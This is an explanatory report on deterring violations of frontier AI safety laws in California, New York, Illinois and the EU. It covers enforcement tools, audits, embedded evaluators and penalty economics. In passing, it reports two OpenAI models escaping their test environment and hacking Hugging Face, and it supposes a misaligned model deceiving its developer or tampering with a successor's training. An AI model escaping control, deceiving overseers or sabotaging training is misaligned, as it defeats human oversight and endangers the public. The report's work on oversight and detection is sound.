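# Deterring violations of AI safety rules when detection is rare and delayed

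## Which AI safety rules carry penalties, and what does it mean to deter a violation?

Deterrence means preventing violations of a rule by leading people to expect that they will lose more than they gain by breaking it. Governments rely on it wherever they cannot watch everyone all the time, as with taxes, pollution and price-fixing, and they have begun to rely on it for the development of the most capable AI models. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the companies training these models to assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, to publish how they make that assessment, and to report serious incidents.

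Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework, the published document that states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, to test each new model before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The test takes two months. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer violates its framework by skipping the test and releases the model two months sooner. A few dozen employees know. The model may well be harmless, in which case no accident will prompt anyone to look for the missing results.

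The developer gains two months of extra sales, and perhaps some customers who would otherwise have signed with the competitor and stayed there. It risks a fine, legal costs, some damage to its reputation, and possibly the loss of its freedom to release models without a court's permission. It complies if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rule. Because it decides before anyone has investigated, it has to estimate the penalty. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, then reduced for the delay, since a fine paid in six years is less of a deterrent than one paid now. A fine equal to the gain therefore offsets it only if payment is certain and immediate.

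Many developers would run a safety test even if no law required it, because their staff think it matters or because they fear what the model might do. Deterrence matters when the pressure to launch on time outweighs those motives. A manager's incentives can also differ from the company's. The manager who skips the test may collect a bonus for the early launch and work somewhere else by the time the company pays the penalty.

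### What California's SB 53 punishes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. As Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, it covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Stricter duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

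A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other topics, how it assesses catastrophic risk, involves third parties and protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). For example, the developer can choose whether to promise a two-month biological-weapons test, but the promise is legally binding once it is in the framework. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer must also publish a transparency report, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment, each time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every quarter.

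Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. Kodama and Chen list four kinds of incident that count: death or injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, as Fortune (2026) reported, about compliance.

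The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalties. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The section applies only to large developers, so a start-up with a very large model and modest revenue must report incidents but owes no penalty under this section if it fails to report them.

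The section also contains no rule for counting violations, so the total penalty in the example is uncertain. The skipped test is one violation. If the transparency report then describes the assessment as complete, that statement is arguably another. A court might conceivably count each missing test separately. The company's exposure is then $1 million or a small multiple of it. For the smallest company in the tier, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

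The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already made accusations similar to the example. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though Fortune reported that the company conceded the wording was "ambiguous". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the group alleged OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not published them. An outsider can find missing publications by reading a company's website, but this would not reveal a test that the company skipped and then reported as done.

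The February dispute also points to a weakness in penalizing companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves. Vague wording gives the developer a defense. A developer that fears the penalty can run the test, or it can write a vaguer framework next year that promises less.

SB 53's incident rules also have a gap. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The episode fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Many of the reportable incidents require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which makes the gap less surprising. OpenAI made the hack public itself and in August asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

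Attorney General Rob Bonta instead sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the hack and similar incidents, according to Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Whatever the court decides, a developer considering a violation has to take into account older, general statutes as well as SB 53 and its cap on penalties.

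### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amendment that set its final text on March 27, 2026. The act now largely follows California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same language on frameworks, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

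New York requires faster reporting than California. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from discovery, which probably gives a developer more room to keep investigating before it concludes that there is anything to report. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies in New York.

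The Attorney General of New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature first passed set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further regulations. The office itself can impose fines of only $1,000 a day, and only in connection with the statement in which a large developer discloses its identity and owners.

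Illinois followed in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act has the same two penalty ceilings as New York's and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, highlight an added requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. An auditor who asked for the results of the promised biological-weapons test would learn that there were none, unless the company forged them.

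The European Union's AI Act sets safety requirements for general-purpose models that apply to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American threshold. Most of the large developers have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Meta has not, and must demonstrate compliance by other means. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the Code sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. It also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, a period that a developer in a hurry would want to shorten.

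The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum fine for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

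The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, a separate category in the AI Act, began on time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the delay and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms the new dates, which are December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

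| Law | Start | Highest penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General only |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General; a state office for ownership disclosures |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General only |
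| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (EU) | Enforcement since August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office |

### Federal preemption and private lawsuits

The three state laws could still lose their force. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House circulated a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption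 of state laws* (2026).

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Barmann noted that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending in mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025. SB 53 remains in force for now, and the New York and Illinois acts are due to take effect on schedule.

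The uncertainty itself affects deterrence. A developer that skips a test today and expects nobody to find out for years may also expect a federal law to have replaced the state law by then. Relying on that would be risky, because the federal law could be stricter. Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI.

Penalties under the state laws also depend on whether one official in each state is willing to bring a case. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits under their acts. California reserves its civil penalties to the Attorney General but has no comparable express bar, as Wilson Sonsini observes. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, attempted private enforcement through the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that Bonta also invoked a few days later. Their *Complaint for Injunctive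 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

The suit seeks an injunction and would not add to the fines a developer faces. But an order to stop would cost a developer far more than $1 million, and plaintiffs of this kind can ask for one without the Attorney General's approval. It is an open question whether a court will read a law on unfair business practices so broadly.

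### Four instruments

A government that wants the developer in the example to run its test has four main instruments. The most obvious is the size of the penalty. Another is detection. Audits, inspections and access to models all raise the detection probability, which is the chance that anyone ever discovers and punishes a given violation, and they can also shorten the wait. Illinois's audits and the AI Office's powers to demand documents and models are examples.

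Whistleblower awards are payments to informants, usually a share of the penalty their information led to. They encourage reports from people who already have the facts, in this case the few dozen employees who know about the missing test. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation, which is different from paying them.

Voluntary self-disclosure means that a company reports its own violation before the authorities learn of it. Authorities encourage this by promising a lower penalty. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents by a deadline, but skipping a test is not in itself such an incident, so the deadlines do not apply to it. A developer that regrets its early release can therefore keep quiet, and probably will unless it expects to lose less by reporting itself.

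The instruments depend on one another. A discount for confessing is worth little to a company that expects never to be caught, and a share of a small penalty is a poor reward for a whistleblower who risks a career. A large penalty does little to deter violations if companies will almost never have to pay it.

### Why compare export controls and foreign bribery?

The AI laws are too new to show how they work in practice. SB 53 is less than a year old, the Commission has had its powers for four months, and the New York and Illinois acts have not taken effect. Evidence has to come from older fields where companies faced a similar choice, and US export controls and foreign bribery law fit better than most. Export controls, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), forbid companies to sell certain goods, including advanced computer chips, to certain buyers or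 countries without a license. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 forbids bribing foreign officials to win business.

In both fields, companies profit from the violation, through a forbidden sale or a contract won with a bribe. They hide it, and it can take years to come to light. The violators include large corporations with lawyers and compliance departments, which can be expected to weigh costs and benefits more deliberately than a street criminal does. American authorities have tried each of the four instruments in at least one of the two fields, so there is a record to examine, though it includes only the violations that were detected.

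The comparison is weakest when it comes to the evidence a violation leaves. A bribe has a recipient and passes through somebody's accounts, and an illegal export has a buyer, a carrier and shipping papers. A skipped test is an omission that needs no partner outside the company and may leave no evidence except missing records and some embarrassing emails. If anything, the enforcement records of BIS and the FCPA probably overstate the odds of catching an AI developer that relies on its own staff's silence.

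The gain from breaking an AI safety rule is also harder to measure. A court can work out the profit from a bribe or an illegal export using the price of the contract or shipment, but a two-month head start has no price. AI developers also write many of their own safety rules, whereas Congress and BIS decide what counts as a bribe or a forbidden export.

AI safety laws also differ in the scale of harm they address. Bribery and illegal exports can do grave damage, but afterward there is usually still a solvent company to fine and a functioning court to impose the fine. AI safety laws aim to prevent events whose damage could exceed what any company can pay. In a November 2026 stock-market filing, which the nonprofits cite in their complaint, Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident. A penalty after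 such an event would come too late to be of much use, so the law has to act on a skipped test before anything has gone wrong.

Monitoring is easier for an AI regulator because only a handful of companies train frontier models, few enough for the regulator to keep staff watching each one. No agency can follow all of the many thousands of exporters and companies that do business abroad.

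## Why would violations be found rarely and late?

A regulator that watches only a few companies can still miss most of what happens inside them. How soon anyone discovers a violation depends mainly on whether it leaves a trace outside the company. The table lists kinds of violation from most to least visible. The times in the last column are rough judgments based on the legal deadlines and the cases below, because the laws are too new for statistics.

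| Violation | Who could find out | How | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required document is missing | Anyone | By checking the company's website | Days |
| A public statement is false | Employees, or outsiders with access to internal records | By comparing the statement with the records | Months with access, perhaps never without it |
| The company does not follow its framework | Employees and auditors, sometimes outside readers | By comparing the framework with test results and release decisions | Days if the company's own publications show it, otherwise years or never |
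| An incident goes unreported | Employees, and victims if there are any | From a victim's records or a leak | Days to months with an outside victim, otherwise perhaps never |
| Risky use of a model inside the company breaks the framework | Employees, or evaluators working on site | From internal logs and conversations | Usually when the company or an insider chooses to speak |

The skipped biological-weapons test belongs in the third row. Once the company publishes a report calling its assessment complete, it has also made a false statement, but this doesn't make it any easier for outsiders to notice.

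### What can outsiders learn from public documents?

Anyone can find out that a developer hasn't published a required document by reading the law and looking online. The Midas Project's September 2026 complaint about unpublished risk assessments concerned this kind of violation. Documents that go only to the government are an exception. If a developer fails to send California its summary of the risks from internal use, the state office that should have received it is the only outsider likely to notice.

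False statements are harder to catch, because a reader can usually judge only whether the published evidence supports them. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which had concluded that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A careful outsider could therefore find within about three months that a report's evidence was too weak to support its conclusion, but this does not show that the conclusion is false.

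Outsiders can learn more when they have access to internal documents. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR was able to read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. Brinsa does not allege a violation, and the public statement may well be accurate. But someone with only the public version could not have known how close to the threshold the company thought it was.

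### Why are incidents and internal use harder to see?

Incident reports come from the developer that had the incident. The state reporting deadlines start only once the developer knows of an incident or has good reason to suspect one, so a developer with poor monitoring will have less to report than a careful one. If the penalty for late reporting were large and nobody checked developers' monitoring, the law could give them a reason not to look for incidents.

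An incident is more likely to become known if it harms someone outside the developer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some of the evidence was presumably on another company's servers, beyond OpenAI's control. A model that misbehaves entirely within its developer's network leaves no evidence outside it.

Testing before release does not fill this gap. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or sabotage their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. It argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with the training of its successor long before the public can use either. And many of the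 risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

Most of what the public knows about internal use comes from the companies themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew on a risk report that Anthropic had published. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz welcomed the company's August 2026 report because it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. That approval depended on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst, which an outside reader cannot check. A developer that publishes its lapses also looks worse than one that hides them, so counting known lapses is a poor way to compare companies.

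### What could an auditor find?

An auditor has the right to ask for records that the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for using that right. Independent experts would verify developers' safety and security claims, and judge the companies' practices against the companies' own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. According to the paper, most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. Developers that grant more access usually do so under private contracts that let them influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish.

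The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, using four "AI Assurance Levels":

- **Level 1** is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
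- **Levels 3 and 4** take still less for granted. At level 4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. They could examine a model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, and records of how the company made decisions, and they could interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarize it for them.

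A developer willing to skip a test secretly may also be willing to show the auditor a false record. A level 1 audit would catch a company that forgot the test or hoped that nobody would ask. It might not catch one that forged the results, and the audit levels designed to detect forgery do not exist yet. Lower-level audits still help deter violations, because forging results takes more accomplices than omitting a test and is harder to excuse afterward.

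Audits can also come long after a violation. Under the Illinois act, a developer that skips a test in January 2027 will not face a mandatory auditor until 2028. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They propose combining periodic deep audits with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and with automated monitoring in between. A review at each release would suit the running example much better than a yearly audit, because it would come when the company is most tempted to cut the test short.

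An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardize contracts so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and create an auditor oversight body modeled on the board that supervises American accounting firms.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for them to have "appropriate" access, but the paper notes that the code does not specify what this means in practice.

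### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since the autumn of 2026, two developers have gone further and let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

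Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories. These terms are less restrictive than those METR accepted earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report, but each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

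The first large product of the new arrangement was METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It can afford this because it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

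Anthropic used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

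OpenAI followed a month later, naming four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

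Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the limits on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee tells an Apollo evaluator that the biological-weapons test never took place. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

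Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has even less access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models, so the pilot will produce no public findings on the least visible kind of violation in the table. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

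Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but considers them a retreat from the pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer.

Evaluators on site probably make secret violations, such as skipping a test, riskier because they can read internal files and talk to staff. But their job is to study how dangerous the models are, not to check compliance with SB 53. An evaluator who notices a breach still has to report it to someone who can punish it, and the terms Transluce published don't mention a regulator. The arrangements are also voluntary so far. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

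### Information requests and measurements of computing power

The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model. These demands work better for investigating a suspicion than for forming one, because officials have to know what to ask for, and a developer that has published a reassuring summary gives them little reason to ask for the underlying results. Officials could avoid this by requesting the raw results of every promised test at every release. There are so few frontier developers that the paperwork would be manageable, and officials could discover a missing test within weeks.

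Measurements of computing power could reveal a different kind of violation. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialized chips for months, which is difficult to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could use such measurements to check compliance, even by a state determined to cheat. An inspector would have to confirm that the developer has described its uses of the chips accurately and left none out.

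Chips could keep secure logs of their own activity, and separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips or measure a data center's power use. Inspectors could then rerun part of a declared training run to see whether it gives the same result. They could also check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing power the data center must have used, since a gap would suggest a hidden project.

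Baker and colleagues conclude that companies or states will probably be able to circumvent the chip-based methods until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start much sooner, but how well they would work is uncertain.

Even mature measurement methods would do little to reveal a skipped safety test, because many of these tests need far less computing power than training does, and their absence would barely show on a power meter. They would be more useful for finding a model that a developer trained without declaring it, or for proving that the model an auditor tested is the one the company runs.

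### The enforcement record so far

The best-documented accusation under SB 53 reached the press within about a week of the alleged violation. The Midas Project made it in a February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The disputed safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

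OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure that ability and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous.

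The accusation came quickly because OpenAI had published both the framework and the risk rating. If it had rated the model one level lower, outsiders would have had no mismatch to point to. It was still unclear whether OpenAI had violated the framework, because that depended on the meaning of a phrase and on an ability that nobody can measure well.

California's Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so a lack of news is weak evidence that officials are doing nothing. Other developers cannot tell whether officials are acting either. California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack invokes general statutes, as does a complaint by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, which accuses OpenAI of violating the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The European Commission's own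 enforcement record, if it has one, is at most four months long.

These cases all involve published documents, a public product or a hack that OpenAI itself announced, so they are the violations, or alleged violations, that were easiest to find. They cannot show how many violations remain secret.

### How can anyone estimate what nobody has found?

Corporate fraud poses the same problem and has a longer record. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in exposing them than the obvious watchdogs: investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market. But a study of reported frauds cannot show how many stayed hidden.

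The difficulty is that the share of companies exposed for fraud is the product of two unknowns:

share exposed = share committing fraud × chance of discovery

If 1 percent of companies are exposed for fraud in a year, perhaps 1 percent commit fraud and the authorities catch them all, or perhaps 10 percent do and the authorities catch a tenth of them. To tell which is true, a researcher needs a group of companies in which nearly every fraud was detected.

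The same three economists later found such a group in the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen collapsed after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001. It had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, all of which had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to search the old accounts for problems, and journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices were searching too.

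The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before November 30, 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The companies had started these frauds before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them.

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the scrutiny after the collapse exposed all the clients' frauds. The chance of discovery in normal conditions is then the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. For example, if fraud were exposed at 1 in 100 other companies and 3 in 100 former Andersen clients, the chance would be one third.

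The estimated share of frauds that come to light varies with the definition of fraud. It is 29 percent for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 34 percent for accounts that companies had to correct for more than clerical errors, 47 percent for securities fraud in general and 52 percent for cases in which the SEC took action. The economists' best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. This estimate combines the frauds that auditors exposed with the corrected accounts, because new auditors were most likely to find nearly all of those. It implies that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, roughly three times as many as are caught.

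The true chance of discovery may well be lower. New auditors surely missed some frauds, and about a quarter of the clients that switched firms kept the same audit partner, who had little reason to expose past mistakes. The Enron scandal also increased scrutiny of companies that had never used Andersen, which narrows the gap between the groups and makes the normal detection rate look higher than it is.

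The estimate could also err in the other direction if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with. The economists looked for signs of this in the years before the collapse and found none. They also compared the groups again in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, and found similar rates of exposed fraud. This suggests that the scrutiny uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just speeding up discoveries that were coming anyway.

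Other weaknesses are harder to test. The estimate depends on one event, and only 21 cases are in the category of fraud exposed by auditors. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies generally settled before a court could decide whether they had intended to deceive. Finally, the 33 percent covers only discovery. The detection probability covers both discovery and punishment, so it is lower, because some companies escape punishment after discovery.

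A detection probability of one third is probably too high for a secret breach of an AI safety framework. A listed company has an outside auditor every year and shareholders who can sue when they lose money. Most AI developers don't yet have a comparable auditor for their safety promises, and a skipped test may cause no losses for years. But one third is much too low for a missing public document, so a single detection probability for all AI violations would hide large differences between them.

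The Illinois audits could provide a better figure from 2028. Frontier developers are too few for a statistical comparison between companies, but each makes many separate promises. Suppose auditors checked 200 promises in depth and found 12 breaches, of which outsiders already knew about 3. The chance of discovery without an audit would then be at most about 25 percent, since the auditors would have missed some breaches too. This estimate would still be less reliable than the Andersen one in an important respect, because developers in Illinois have more than a year to tidy their records, while Andersen's clients had no warning.

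## How large must a penalty be when detection is unlikely and slow?

Suppose the developer that skipped its biological-weapons test earns an extra $200 million by releasing early. Economists have worked out how far a fine must exceed the gain to make up for the chance that the developer escapes punishment and for the delay before it pays.

### The chance of escaping punishment

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968, gave the economics of law enforcement its modern form. Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time and money on something else. Under this assumption, offenders face different costs and benefits from other people but need not differ in psychology. The assumption probably describes companies with finance departments better than it describes burglars.

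Let g be the gain from a violation, p the detection probability and F the penalty. F includes everything the developer loses if the authorities punish it, such as the fine, any profit it has to hand over and its legal costs. With probability 1 − p the developer escapes and keeps g. With probability p it pays, and is left with g − F. On average it therefore makes

(1 − p) × g + p × (g − F) = g − pF

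The violation is worthwhile if this is positive. To deter it, the expected penalty pF must be greater than g, which means that

F > g/p

If the developer in the example has a 10 percent chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter a violation. The penalty multiplier, which is the ratio of penalty to gain at which the expected penalty equals the gain, is 10. At that multiplier, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation deters only violations worth less than $100,000 to the developer.

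Polinsky and Shavell (2005) use the same condition in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, their survey of the work that followed Becker. They count money saved on a precaution as part of the gain, so g includes the money saved by not running the test as well as the profit from the early launch.

Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of p, as Craswell (1999) points out in *Deterrence and Damages*. If its managers think p is 2 percent when it is really 10 percent, a $2 billion penalty won't deter them, and the law would need a $10 billion one. An enforcement agency can narrow that gap by publicizing the cases it wins, but it can do little until it has won some.

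The condition also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that the developer cares only about the average outcome. If a $2 billion fine would ruin a company, the company may fear a 10 percent chance of that fine more than a certain loss of $200 million, and a smaller penalty would then be enough. Deterring a company that likes risk takes a larger penalty. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Delay may be another explanation, because a government that catches more offenders often also catches them sooner.

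### The cost of waiting

Delay weakens a fine. In *Crime and (with a lag) punishment*, Listokin (2007) gives the example of someone who can borrow at 10 percent, for whom a $10 fine today is as severe as an $11 fine in a year. The 10 percent is the discount rate, r, the rate at which a future payment loses weight with each year of delay.

A fine F that the developer pays after T years therefore weighs only F/(1 + r)^T when it decides whether to skip the test. Putting this into Becker's condition gives

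F > g × (1 + r)^T / p

If a developer would gain $200 million from a violation, has a 10 percent chance of being caught, would pay the penalty five years later and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the penalty must exceed $200 million × 1.61 / 0.1, or about $3.2 billion, where 1.61 is approximately 1.1 to the fifth power. That is 16 times the gain, compared with 10 times if the developer paid immediately. At a discount rate of 30 percent, the penalty would have to exceed about $7.4 billion, or 37 times the gain.

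### Discovery at an unknown time

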